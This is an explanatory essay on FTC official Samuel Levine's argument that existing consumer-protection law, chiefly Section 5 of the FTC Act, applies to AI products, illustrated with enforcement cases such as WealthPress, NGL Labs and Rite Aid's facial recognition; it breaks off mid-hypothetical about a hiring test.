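# Samuel Levine's argument that consumer-protection law has no exemption for AI

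## Levine's office and the law he relied on

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the economy. Samuel Levine directed its Bureau of Consumer Protection from 2021 to January 2025, under Chair Lina Khan. In speeches and interviews in 2023 and 2024, he argued that AI products are not exempt from the laws that already cover other products sold to the public. He relied mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. The practical effect of his argument depends on what Section 5 covers and what the FTC can do to a company that violates it.

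### The director and his speeches

According to the FTC, the bureau collects complaints, investigates and sues companies, develops rules, and educates consumers and businesses. Before joining the FTC, Levine prosecuted predatory for-profit colleges at the office of the Illinois Attorney General. He then worked in the FTC's Midwest office and as an adviser to Commissioner Rohit Chopra. He became acting director in June 2021, and the commissioners approved his permanent appointment 5–0, according to the FTC's announcement. *FTC appoints consumer protection and competition directors* (2021), a notice from the law firm Orrick, gives 28 September 2021 as the date Khan made that appointment. Levine left the agency after eight years, the week after his *Farewell Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2025) of 16 January.

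A bureau director strongly influences which companies the FTC investigates but cannot decide a case. Under the federal regulation on the bureau, which LegalFix reprints, its staff investigate, prosecute and negotiate settlements. Only the commissioners, voting as a body, can issue a complaint or accept a settlement.

Levine wrote in a footnote to *Believing in the FTC* (2023), his talk at Harvard Law School on 1 April, that the views in it were "mine alone". He repeated the disclaimer that September in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (2023), a speech to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. The speeches therefore bound neither the Commission nor any court, and nobody could lose a case for contradicting one. But they are good evidence of how the official in charge of consumer investigations meant to use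 the law, and companies had reason to read them closely.

### Section 5 and its general terms

Section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, makes unlawful "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in or affecting commerce. The exceptions are banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, common carriers, airlines, and firms to the extent that a 1921 statute on meatpacking and stockyards covers them. The Act also limits its definition of a corporation to bodies that do business for their own profit or that of their members, as the FTC (2025) notes in an overview of its powers. All of these limits depend on the kind of organisation, not the technology it uses, so a bank that puts a chatbot on its website is beyond the FTC's reach under Section 5 because it is a bank.

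Congress chose the general wording on purpose. A 1914 committee report warned that if Congress tried to define each forbidden practice, "it would undertake an endless task". The FTC quoted that line in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness and explained that any list of bad practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. Congress therefore left the Commission to identify unfair practices as they appeared, subject to court review. The 1914 Act mentioned only methods of competition, and a 1938 amendment added the words about unfair or deceptive acts, but the FTC said lawyers had always read the original phrase as covering most consumer cases too.

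This history suits Levine's argument that an old law already covers a new product well, because Congress drafted the law so that it would not need a new statute for each new way of doing business. The drawback is that the law is vague. The FTC conceded in the same 1980 statement that uncertainty about unfairness had been "honestly troublesome" for some businesses.

At Harvard, Levine described the FTC's history as one of acting early in new markets. In the 1930s it was one of the first agencies to challenge deceptive radio advertising. In the 1940s and 1950s it was among the first to challenge tobacco marketing, bringing a run of cigarette cases in 1942–43 and issuing advertising guides in 1955. In the 1990s its investigation of KidCom, a children's website, helped lead Congress to pass the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Levine credited all of this to the "broad, flexible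 authority" Congress had granted the agency.

The radio example helps Levine most. He cites a 1935 article in which the FTC's chair discussed the agency's review of radio advertisements. The statute did not yet contain the words "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the agency was already extending general language to a new medium. KidCom is a more awkward precedent because it ended with Congress writing a specific law for children's data. It supports the claim that the FTC can act before Congress does, but gives much less support to the idea that the general law is enough by itself.

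### Deception and substantiation

For deception the working definition comes from a letter to Congress, the policy statement of the FTC (1983). It has three elements:

- There must be a claim, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
- The FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller aims at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the standard is a reasonable member of that group.
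- The point must be material, which means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about safety, cost or whether the product works.

One case in the letter concerned a seller who advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery, the legal term for exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. The Commission rejected the defence because the phrase, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, would make buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others. The law does not protect against every possible misunderstanding, however. A bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few customers think it came from Denmark.

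The FTC also considers an advertisement's overall impression. Fine print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline.

Congress has never adopted this definition. Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 letter, and James Miller, the chairman who signed it, had wanted Congress to define deception in the statute. The FTC still cites the letter for its definition of deception, but the definition is the agency's synthesis of decided cases, and a court can read Section 5 differently.

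Substantiation is the evidence that an advertiser must have for a factual claim. The FTC's policy statement requires advertisers and their agencies to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it. According to FTC training slides, this duty covers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states. Speaking to the advertising industry in September 2023, Levine gave the example of a promise that a customer can lose ten pounds in one week. A company that prints this promise before it has evidence has already broken the rule, even if it looks for evidence afterwards. The FTC can ask what evidence the company held on the day the advertisement appeared, and does not have to run its own trial to prove that nobody loses the weight. A seller of a new and poorly tested product may have little evidence to show.

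The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. At a minimum, the advertiser must have the evidence it tells the public it has, according to the FTC's guide for small businesses, reproduced in FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Unfairness

Unfairness does not require a false statement. The FTC's 1980 statement gives the example of Holland Furnace, whose servicemen took apart home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services or replacement parts. The owners may have understood what was happening, but they could not do much about it while their furnaces were in pieces.

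The test for unfairness has been in the statute, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n), since 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the 1980 statement, where the test originated, injury usually means lost money or a risk to health and safety. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional harm ordinarily does not either, but a small loss to a large number of people can be substantial. When the FTC weighs injury against benefits, it must also consider the burden a remedy would place on society, including weaker incentives to innovate, and a good lawyer for an AI company would start with that point.

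These limits exist because the FTC had overreached. In the 1970s the Commission used unfairness to legislate against what it saw as violations of public policy, and Congress objected, as the FTC (2003) recounted in a paper on the doctrine's history. The 1980 statement and the 1994 amendment replaced that approach with a cost-benefit test. The agency then retreated and hardly used unfairness at all in the 1990s.

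Levine openly criticized the thinking behind the 1980 statement, describing it at Harvard as a declaration that markets largely correct themselves and need no oversight so long as consumers have choices. That description is a little unfair. The signatories did expect markets to correct themselves "normally", but they also said that some sales techniques stop consumers from choosing freely and that the agency should then step in. Levine's disagreement could not change the test, because Congress had put it in the statute. A director who wanted to call a new practice unfair had to meet all three parts of it.

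### What the FTC can obtain

When the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking Section 5, it can bring a case before its own administrative law judge or in federal court. If the FTC wins the administrative case, the company receives an order to stop the practice, which it can challenge in a court of appeals. In federal court, the FTC can ask for an injunction, a judge's order that forbids the conduct from then on.

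A company can also settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it accepts a binding order and gives up its right to court review without admitting liability. The public then has thirty days to comment before the Commission decides whether to make the order final. The resulting consent order is enforceable like any other order. But no court has decided whether the company broke the law, so consent orders are better evidence of how the FTC interprets Section 5 than of what the statute means.

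The FTC ordinarily cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Civil penalties are available mainly against a company that breaks an existing order or a specific FTC rule. The statute sets the penalty for breaking an order at up to $10,000 per violation and treats each day of a continuing failure as a separate offence. The FTC adjusts such figures for inflation, and by 2023 the maximum for breaking a rule was $50,120 per violation, the figure Levine gave at Harvard. If the Commission has already condemned a practice in a litigated case, it can also seek penalties from other companies that carry on with the practice knowing it to be unlawful. In practice, the FTC sends them a notice first so that it can prove they knew.

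New rules could close the gap, but the FTC must have reason to believe that an unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent before it proposes a rule against it. The agency must also offer hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. These requirements make rulemaking poorly suited to very new practices.

Refunds were the other deterrent, and the FTC lost its main way to obtain them shortly before Levine took over the bureau, in the Supreme Court case *AMG Capital Management, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The case involved Scott Tucker's companies, which made payday loans online. A customer who borrowed $300 would think the total repayment was $390, but the fine print renewed the loan automatically unless the customer opted out, and the bill could reach $975. Between 2008 and 2012 the companies took more than $1.3 billion in deceptive charges. The FTC sued under Section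 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a court to grant a "permanent injunction", and a district court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that an injunction prevents future harm rather than repairing past harm, as a refund does. Congress had also provided for refunds in Section 19, but with conditions. The FTC must first win an administrative case begun within three years of the violation. It must then sue for the money within a year of the final order and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Breyer thought Congress was unlikely to have written those conditions if Section 13(b) already let the agency skip them.

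The FTC had relied heavily on the shortcut. In fiscal year 2019, its federal court cases produced $723.2 million in refunds and surrendered profits, and it filed 49 complaints in court compared with 21 administrative ones. The Court told the agency it could ask Congress for more power, which Levine later did. He said in September 2023 that the loss had made the bureau's work "much harder". The FTC could still get money in settlements, as it did from the online counselling service BetterHelp, and seek refunds from companies that broke a specific rule.

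*AMG* did not change the definitions of deception and unfairness, so it does not weaken the claim that Section 5 covers AI, but it does reduce how much that coverage would help consumers. A company that deceives its customers for the first time, breaks no specific rule and refuses to settle may face only an order to stop in the short run.

The narrower laws in Levine's speeches matter partly because many such laws carry civil penalties from the first violation. Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, had to pay $275 million under COPPA, the largest civil penalty ever for breaking an FTC rule, according to Levine's Harvard talk. By its own count, the FTC enforces or administers more than 70 laws. Besides COPPA, those Levine cited included the Telemarketing Sales Rule, the Fair Credit Reporting Act on consumer reports, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act on online subscriptions,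 and the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to some health apps.

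## What Levine claimed, and how it relates to Lina Khan's position

Levine discussed AI near the end of his Harvard talk on 1 April 2023. He said that the FTC welcomes innovation, but that "being innovative is not a license to be reckless". He did not present this as a new position. The FTC had warned in 2021 that automated tools with a discriminatory effect might violate the FTC Act. It had also told companies not to make claims about AI that they could not back up. The week before the talk, it had warned them against rushing AI products to market before assessing the risk of fraud and other harm.

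Khan supplied the famous wording, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," in an FTC announcement of a joint pledge. On 25 April 2023, she and officials from the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission pledged to enforce their existing laws as automated systems spread. The pledge covered civil rights, equal opportunity and fair competition, so her phrase applied to more law than Levine's bureau enforced.

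Levine made the same point as Khan in other words. He did not use her phrase in the AI passages of his speeches of April 2023, September 2023 and September 2024. He came closest in the September 2024 speech, where he said that AI robocalls are "not exempt" from the Telemarketing Sales Rule.

### Khan's essay and the later statements

Eight days after the joint announcement, Khan added a historical argument in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* (2023), a *New York Times* essay. She called the growth of technology companies two decades earlier a "cautionary tale" for generative AI, as Bove reported in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (2023). Companies had promised free online services and ended up making money from them through "extensive surveillance".

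Khan also feared that AI would help scammers, but her main concern was competition, because a few large businesses controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that any AI start-up would need. Her model for a better outcome was the government's 1969 antitrust suit against IBM. Under that pressure, IBM began to sell its software separately from its computers, a change she credited with "trillions of dollars of growth".

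Levine took up the historical comparison in his speech to the National Advertising Division on 19 September 2023, citing Khan's essay. He used it mainly to argue about privacy and self-regulation, which suited his job and his audience. He said the FTC would not "let those looking to monetize AI write their own rules".

Khan repeated her phrase at an FTC roundtable on 4 October 2023, according to *FTC Chair Lina Khan* (2023), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, and again at the Carnegie Endowment on 13 March 2024. At Carnegie she said that people in the early 2000s had expected market-power problems in digital markets to "self-correct". *FTC Chair Khan* (2024), a report from Mintz's government-affairs affiliate, ML Strategies, described her as echoing Levine's September speech.

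The influence seems to have run both ways, though the evidence is stronger for Khan's influence on Levine. His footnote shows that he drew on her essay. The echo is the lawyers' interpretation, and Khan had compared AI with Web 2.0, the internet of social networks and user-made content, before Levine did. The complaint about self-correcting markets is more likely to be his, since he had made it at Harvard a month before her essay appeared. Khan was also Levine's boss, so they could know each other's views without reading them in print.

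In 2024 Levine spoke at the FTC's AI summit on 25 January and gave the Reidenberg Lecture at Fordham on 17 April. In June he told Axios that "the law hasn't changed" because of AI, and that the obligations of companies that use it hadn't changed either. He also thought some technology companies were hoping the FTC would repeat its approach to Web 2.0, and he told them not to expect that.

Levine returned to the National Advertising Division on 16 September 2024. In *A Record of Results for American Consumers* (Levine, 2024), he said he had made clear a year earlier that the FTC would not create a "regulatory sandbox" for AI, an arrangement that lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. The 2023 speech does not use that term, but his refusal to let AI companies write their own rules amounts to much the same thing. He denied being "anti-AI" and argued that action against baseless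 claims stops companies with real innovations from losing business to cheats.

### What he did and did not claim

A listener could take the no-exemption argument in at least three ways:

- Existing law covers AI products and companies that use AI.
- Existing law covers every harm that AI may cause.
- Nobody needs to write any new law for AI.

Levine argued only that existing law covers AI, and he made the argument most fully in September 2023. He said that companies can be liable under the FTC Act and other laws if they defraud the public by using AI or pretending to use it, or if they help others do so. He also said that companies that rely on algorithms to make decisions should check that the algorithms don't produce unlawful bias, and that companies must have evidence for their claims about AI. These are ordinary applications of rules that already bind sellers of other products, such as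 diet pills and used cars.

He never said that those rules cover every harm. He told Axios that the FTC Act was a "viable tool", a modest description. In the 2023 speech he listed AI questions on which there was no agreement even about the goal: how transparent companies should be, how they should report their systems' weaknesses, and what rights creators have. Section 5 does not obviously settle any of these questions.

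Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter was more explicit at the October roundtable. According to Mintz, she said that the FTC Act's prohibitions apply to AI as much as to every other new technology of the past hundred years, but that AI may also create "gaps in the law that need to be filled". Levine seems to have held both views, which are compatible. But in his 2023 and 2024 speeches to the Division, he did not name an AI harm that he thought Section 5 could not reach, so it is hard to tell how large he believed the gaps were.

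The claim that no new law is needed is the hardest to attribute to Levine, because he spent much of his time asking for new law. In 2022 the FTC proposed a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. Posing as a bank to scam people was already illegal, but the rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds from first offenders. Levine gave the example of a scammer who clones a voice.

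The rule took effect on 1 April 2024. It covered only the impersonation of businesses and government, so it did not apply to a scammer who clones the voice of someone's grandson. The FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have banned supplying scammers with the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation. Under that theory, a company is liable for giving others the means to deceive consumers.

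The FTC also proposed a rule against fake reviews in the summer of 2023 and had finalized it by the time Levine addressed the Division in September 2024. In 2023 he expected the rule to "up the ante" for anyone who used AI to generate reviews. The FTC was still considering whether to propose rules on algorithmic decision-making.

The FTC makes these rules with powers it already has, but Levine also wanted action from Congress. Through Axios, he asked Congress to restore the refund power that the Supreme Court took away in *AMG*, and to provide enough resources to fight what he feared would be "a real scourge of AI-related fraud". In September 2023 he had promised that when the FTC's tools fell short, it would be "upfront with Congress" about what it needed. Law360's *FTC Won't Repeat Privacy 'Mistake' With AI, Bureau Chief Says* described this as readiness to press Congress for guardrails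 on AI.

That headline promise is a little weaker in the speech itself, where it depends on the FTC first finding its tools inadequate. Refund powers and a bigger budget would help against any fraud, whether or not it involved AI. In these statements Levine wanted Congress to act, but he did not propose an AI statute. He told Axios that the government did not necessarily need something like a "Bureau of AI", since AI was spreading into every market the FTC already watched. That comment was about how to organize the government, and it leaves open what laws Congress should pass.

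### The lesson he drew from internet privacy

Levine's case for acting early rests on what the FTC did about online privacy. His argument has four steps:

1. In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to recommend that Congress write fair information principles, a set of basic standards for handling personal data, into law. Less than eighteen months later, it dropped the request.
2. Self-regulation took the place of a law. The FTC confined itself largely to checking that websites posted privacy policies and kept to them.
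3. Serious harms resulted. Levine listed routine tracking of where people worship and whether they are trying to conceive, an 18-fold rise in losses from fraud that began on social media between 2017 and 2021, the collapse of local news, and a mental health crisis among teenagers.
4. AI is now in a similar position, so the FTC should not make the same choice again.

The record supports the account of 2000 and 2001, but the FTC's request in 2000 was a brief departure from its usual policy. Levine's footnotes in the 2024 speech show that the agency had told a House subcommittee in 1998 that it preferred self-regulation. Timothy Muris, the new chairman, returned to that policy in October 2001 and predicted that "industry will continue to make privacy a priority". Levine set this prediction beside the FTC's $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019, a $170 million settlement with Google and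 YouTube the same year, and a 2024 lawsuit against TikTok.

It is much harder to show that the 2001 decision caused the harms. Levine did not work out what would have happened if the FTC had kept asking. His successor as bureau director, Christopher Mufarrige, said in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025* (2025) that an agency should compare the benefits of any action with the "but-for world", in which it does not act. He was discussing the use of agency resources in general, but it is fair to apply the test to Levine's history.

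The argument has several gaps under that test. Congress might have ignored the FTC in 2001, as it did after the FTC resumed asking for privacy legislation in 2012. A law on personal data would probably not have saved local newspapers, and it is unclear how much fraud it would have stopped. Two of Levine's examples, the YouTube and TikTok cases, even weaken the argument. Both concerned children's data, which COPPA already protected, and COPPA did not prevent the conduct that the FTC alleged.

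Two days after his speech to the Division, Levine conceded part of this in *Surveillance in the Shadows* (2023), a speech to the Consumer Data Industry Association. He said that the legislation the FTC wanted in 2000 "would likely not suffice today", but he still called it a "serious mistake" to prefer self-regulation to basic, binding protections. He also made a good point about timing, which was that by the time the FTC asked again, "powerful interests were already lined up" against laws that could limit their earnings from data. A weak law passed in 2000 would at least have given Congress something to amend.

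Levine also had evidence that the prospect of a law changed how companies behaved. He told the Division, citing the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle's history of the FTC's privacy work, that self-regulatory efforts sped up after the FTC called for legislation and collapsed after it stopped. If that is right, the FTC gave up leverage in 2001, whatever Congress would have done, which makes a decent case for calling for legislation early. It does not show that the FTC's decision caused the state of the internet twenty years later, and certainly not that it caused teenagers' unhappiness. Levine himself said only that many people blame that unhappiness "in part" on social media.

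The comparison with AI also has problems. The FTC knew what it wanted from Congress in 2000, but by Levine's own account nobody had agreed on the goals of AI policy in 2023, and a regulator that acts before it knows its goals can easily do harm. The dates also fit poorly, because Khan placed the start of Web 2.0 in the mid-2000s, in a passage that MediaPost quoted, so the FTC dropped its request before the social networks that she and Levine had in mind were a large business.

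Levine could answer that his immediate plans for AI avoided the disputed goals. He proposed to act against fraud, unlawful discrimination and false claims, which few people defend. The timing may even support his case, because a basic privacy law would already have been in force when the social networks arrived. He also saw a direct connection between the two periods, because companies in 2023 were changing their privacy policies to collect more data and use it in new ways, and some were building AI systems on data they had gathered under the old regime. "One self-regulatory failure is begetting another," he said. That point would hold even if AI and the early internet had little else in common.

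The history fits less well with the claim that existing law covers AI. Section 5 applied to most internet companies during those twenty years, and Levine told the data industry that the FTC should take "great pride" in how it had used the law online. The policy he called a mistake was in large part a decision to enforce existing law instead of seeking a new one. If the results were as bad as he said, Section 5 was not enough to protect people. His history is therefore a better argument for new legislation than for relying on existing law.

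Levine would probably have accepted that about privacy, where he thought the failure to legislate was a grave error. Even Mufarrige, who accused the Khan-era Commission of acting like a "roving legislature", called the lack of a comprehensive privacy law a significant hurdle for the FTC. For AI, Levine wanted the FTC to use Section 5 more aggressively than it had in 2001. The older approach relied on privacy policies, which only about one in five Americans regularly reads, according to a survey he cited. At Harvard he described newer orders that limit what data a company may collect and share, regardless of what its policy says.

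### When he thought self-regulation could work

Levine delivered his warning about self-regulation to a self-regulatory body, and he was complimentary about his hosts. He told the National Advertising Division that self-regulation can succeed under these conditions:

- It has clear and meaningful policy objectives.
- A dedicated and independent institution writes and enforces the rules.
- A clear legal framework lies behind the scheme, and an outside enforcer such as the FTC can act when it fails. He considered this the most important condition.

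He thought advertising met all of them. The Division wants advertisements to be truthful and is independent enough to make decisions its participants dislike. The FTC has spent years explaining what honest advertising requires. Companies also have a selfish reason to take part. They complain about competitors' false advertisements because those can take their customers.

Levine did not find these conditions in AI. The industry had no agreed objectives, and he saw no sign that companies would police one another over data. When one AI company collects more personal data, its rivals have good reason to copy it and no obvious reason to object, and he described companies as "racing in lockstep" to collect more. Neither Congress nor the industry had set any real limits on that collection. Levine quoted a 2009 statement in which Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour warned the FTC against endorsing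 self-regulation where an industry had not "articulated meaningful standards or agreed to be held accountable".

This is a convincing account of data collection, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If Section 5 already covers AI, AI companies already have a law and an outside enforcer behind them, which is the condition he thought most important. He could reply that a general ban is not yet a clear framework, and that the FTC had decades of advertising cases to guide companies but very few about AI. That reply works for training data and for how companies report their systems' flaws. It works much less well for advertisements about AI products, because the goal is the same truthfulness that the Division already enforces and competitors have the same reason to complain.

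## How Levine applied deception and unfairness to AI

Most of Levine's AI cases were also about advertising. In his speeches to the National Advertising Division, he distinguished companies that make false claims about AI from scammers who use AI to deceive people. He was also concerned about companies whose AI systems hurt people without anyone lying to them. The FTC can challenge the false claims and the scams as deception, but it usually has to challenge the harmful systems as unfair, which requires more proof.

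### False claims about AI

In 2023 Levine said WealthPress was the FTC's first case over a baseless claim about an algorithm. WealthPress, a Florida company, sold trading tips through at least 85 services, each fronted by a supposed expert. One told viewers of a five-minute video that they could make $24,840 or more every week, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). He said he had hired programmers to build a tool that spotted good trades in advance, and that one trade had returned over 400% overnight while he spent the day fishing.

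The FTC alleged that he had not hired a team to develop the algorithm and that many of the advertised trades had never taken place. WealthPress had searched old price records for large jumps and pretended to have predicted them. The FTC also alleged that the company admitted, in a disclaimer buried on its website, that it had no evidence customers were likely to make the advertised profits.

WealthPress settled for about $1.7 million, with more than $1.2 million for refunds, which the FTC later sent out, and $500,000 as a civil penalty. The FTC could seek a penalty for a first offence because in October 2021 it had sent the company a notice about earnings claims the agency had already found unlawful. The FTC also charged WealthPress under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act and said these were the first civil penalties under that law.

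WealthPress is a weak example of an AI case. The FTC challenged promises of income, and it described the product as "an algorithm or strategy". Its case would have been just as strong if the expert had claimed to rely on intuition instead.

Automators AI, which claimed to use artificial intelligence, charged people to run online stores for them on Amazon and Walmart and offered to teach others to run their own. *Can't Lie About Your AI*, a note from the law firm Kelley Drye, quotes a promise of "4k-6k consistently monthly net profits" and reports that the defendants took in at least $22 million. The FTC alleged that the vast majority of clients did not recover their investment, and that Amazon and Walmart routinely suspended or closed the stores for breaking their policies.

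The defendants settled in February 2024. The judgment was for $21,765,902.65, but they did not have to pay all of it because they could not afford to. Two of the three owners accepted a lifetime ban on selling this kind of business or coaching. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2024) also bars all the defendants from falsely claiming that their products use AI to increase profits. In June 2024 the FTC brought a very similar case against FBA Machine, another seller of supposedly AI-powered stores, which also settled and accepted a ban.

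NGL Labs is a better example because the disputed claim was about what an AI system could do. Its app let teenagers receive anonymous messages. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), which the Los Angeles District Attorney joined, NGL advertised "world class AI content moderation". "World class" alone might pass as puffery, but NGL also made claims that anyone can check, saying that its system used deep learning to filter out bullying and could understand emojis in context.

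One news outlet found that NGL's filter let through "You're fat" and "Everyone hates you", and another found that it did not block threatening messages with a knife emoji. An assistant principal in New York complained that students were using the app to send threats. The FTC alleged that NGL knew about these problems and did not change its claims.

NGL and its founders agreed to pay $5 million, including $4.5 million for consumers and a $500,000 civil penalty to the District Attorney's office. According to the FTC, they also agreed to keep under-18s off the app and not to misrepresent what their AI could do. It is unclear how much of the money was for the AI claim, since the case also covered fake messages, hidden subscription charges and children's data.

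The NGL settlement also leaves open whether a company whose filter catches 95% of abusive messages can still say that it "filters out bullying". Every filter misses some abuse, so a few missed messages do not prove that a company lied. The answer depends on how much protection a reasonable parent would expect from that wording.

The NGL case most clearly illustrates Levine's argument that such cases protect honest innovators. Suppose one company has tested its app's filter and admits that it misses some messages, while a rival has tested nothing and promises complete safety. Parents cannot easily compare the filters, so many will choose the app that promises more. The honest company loses users and has less reason to spend money on a better filter.

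The argument is less convincing for WealthPress and Automators, because no honest company can compete to sell effortless wealth. Substantiating claims also costs honest companies money, and testing is a greater burden for a start-up than for Google. But a start-up can avoid most of that cost by making smaller claims. In September 2024 Levine promised more such cases before the end of the year, and the FTC announced a group of them, Operation AI Comply, later that month.

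### Fraud committed with AI

Deception law readily covers scammers who use AI. If someone clones a man's voice and asks his grandmother for bail money, the caller has lied about who is speaking, and she pays because of the lie. A fake review misleads readers about whether a real customer wrote it. Both are deceptive whether a person or a machine produced the words. The FTC can also use the Telemarketing Sales Rule against AI robocalls, and it can use its newer rules against impersonation and fake reviews.

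Levine had far fewer cases here than one would expect from the law. In September 2024, he told the Division that the FTC had already sued a firm over AI fraud. He meant Automators, which the FTC had accused of lying about AI rather than using it to deceive people. In his 2023 and 2024 speeches to the Division, he cited no case against anyone who had cloned a voice.

In another part of the NGL case, the FTC alleged that the company wrote more than 1,000 messages, such as "I know what you did", and automatically sent millions of them to users as if they came from friends. NGL then offered a subscription, for up to $9.99 a week, to users who wanted to know "who sent" a message. One founder wrote that many of the harassment complaints seemed to come from these fake messages. The FTC called the messages computer-generated but did not claim that a language model wrote them. The legal analysis would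 be the same for a chatbot, which could impersonate friends more convincingly.

The harder problem is finding the scammers, some of whom call from abroad, so the FTC also went after companies that help them reach people. In July 2023 more than 100 enforcement agencies announced over 180 actions against unwanted calls. The FTC's targets included internet phone providers and Fluent, which had sold hundreds of millions of leads to telemarketers. Levine said in 2024 that the strategy was working, citing a fall in Do Not Call complaints to less than half their 2021 level. But complaints had already dropped from 3.4 million to 1.8 million between fiscal years 2021 and 2022, according to a footnote in his 2023 speech, and the 2023 crackdown cannot explain that part of the fall.

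In November 2023 the FTC also announced the Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest that invited the public to propose ways to protect people from cloned voices. Entries could address fraud or the misuse of creative work, such as a performer's voice. A panel of experts judged them, and the FTC announced four winners in April 2024. Levine called the winners promising but said there was "no single solution to AI-fueled fraud". The contest was a sensible addition to enforcement, because a lawsuit usually comes after victims have sent the money.

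### Rite Aid and harm without a false claim

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. In its complaint of 19 December 2023, the FTC (2023) alleged that the system worked like this:

1. Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, often from poor-quality photographs. It told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".
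2. Cameras in the stores compared shoppers' faces with the list.
3. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually without the score that showed how confident it was.
4. The alert carried an instruction. The most common was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

Rite Aid's system made thousands of mistakes. One watchlist entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores across the country. In another incident, employees called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave before they realized that the photograph in the system showed, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it and did not track its false matches afterwards. An internal presentation on expanding the programme listed the reaction of the media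 and customers as the only risk.

Deception fits these facts poorly because Rite Aid had made no claim to shoppers about the system's accuracy and had told employees not to mention the system. The FTC could have called that silence a misleading omission, but Rite Aid could have fixed the omission by posting a sign at the door, which would not have prevented any false accusations. A false-advertising case against the first software vendor would have been hard to make because the vendor's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy.

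Unfairness fits the Rite Aid case much better than deception does. The FTC alleged that shoppers had suffered substantial injury, including public accusations, searches and removal from stores. It needed to show more than humiliation, and losing access to a pharmacy is a more concrete injury. A wrongful police call can also endanger someone. Shoppers could hardly avoid a system they did not know about. Rite Aid's best defence would have been that the cameras reduced theft, but the FTC could have replied that tested software and trained staff would have reduced it too.

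The FTC borrowed an idea from advertising law to make its case against Rite Aid. In a blog post, it quoted its allegation that Rite Aid had no "reasonable basis" to think any given match was accurate. The FTC uses the same phrase when it requires advertisers to substantiate their claims. It was now arguing for a modest extension of that rule, under which a company also needs evidence before it acts against a customer because of a machine's output.

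The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The FTC also required the company to tell customers about any biometric surveillance it used and to delete, within five years, the biometric data it collected. Levine described these restrictions to the Division but mentioned no payment to the shoppers. He concluded that companies should use AI "responsibly, or not at all".

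### Passport and discrimination as unfairness

Three months before the Rite Aid complaint, Levine told the Division that in an earlier case the FTC had "laid the groundwork" for a claim about algorithmic bias. In October 2022 the agency had accused Passport Automotive, a group of car dealers, of charging junk fees and discriminating against Black and Latino customers. It had accused another dealer, Napleton, of discrimination that April, but Levine described Passport as the first case to challenge discrimination under the FTC Act itself.

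The Act does not mention race, so the argument has to rely on the unfairness test. A customer who pays more for a car because she is Black has lost money. She can't reasonably avoid the loss if she doesn't know what white customers pay, and overcharging her brings other customers no obvious benefit. The FTC may cite public policy against discrimination as further evidence, but Congress has barred it from making public policy the main basis for an unfairness finding.

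The same argument can apply to software because the test is based on injury and does not require intent. A company that uses a biased algorithm could not defeat an unfairness claim by showing that nobody meant to discriminate, although the FTC would still have to show that the algorithm caused the harm.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid applied part of this theory. The law firm Perkins Coie described it as the first AI discrimination case under Section 5 and expected the FTC to keep using unfairness to require reasonable safeguards. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The FTC also alleged that low-confidence matches were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group and for watchlist entries with typically feminine names.

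That evidence is indirect, because a low confidence score makes an error more likely but does not prove one. The discrimination argument was also not essential to the case, since a false accusation of theft injures people of any race. Rite Aid is therefore little help in judging whether discrimination alone would be enough if the software made few outright errors.

### A hiring tool sold as "bias-free"

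A hiring tool is a harder test. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FTC to investigate Aon, which sells hiring technology. According to Axios, the ACLU alleged that Aon had deceptively marketed it as "bias-free" and able to "improve diversity". Levine would not comment on the complaint but said the agency was ready for such cases. The ACLU's allegations are not findings, so an invented example is safer to work through.

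Suppose a vendor sells employers a "bias-free" online test. Sixty of every 100 white applicants pass, compared with 40 of every 100 Black applicants.

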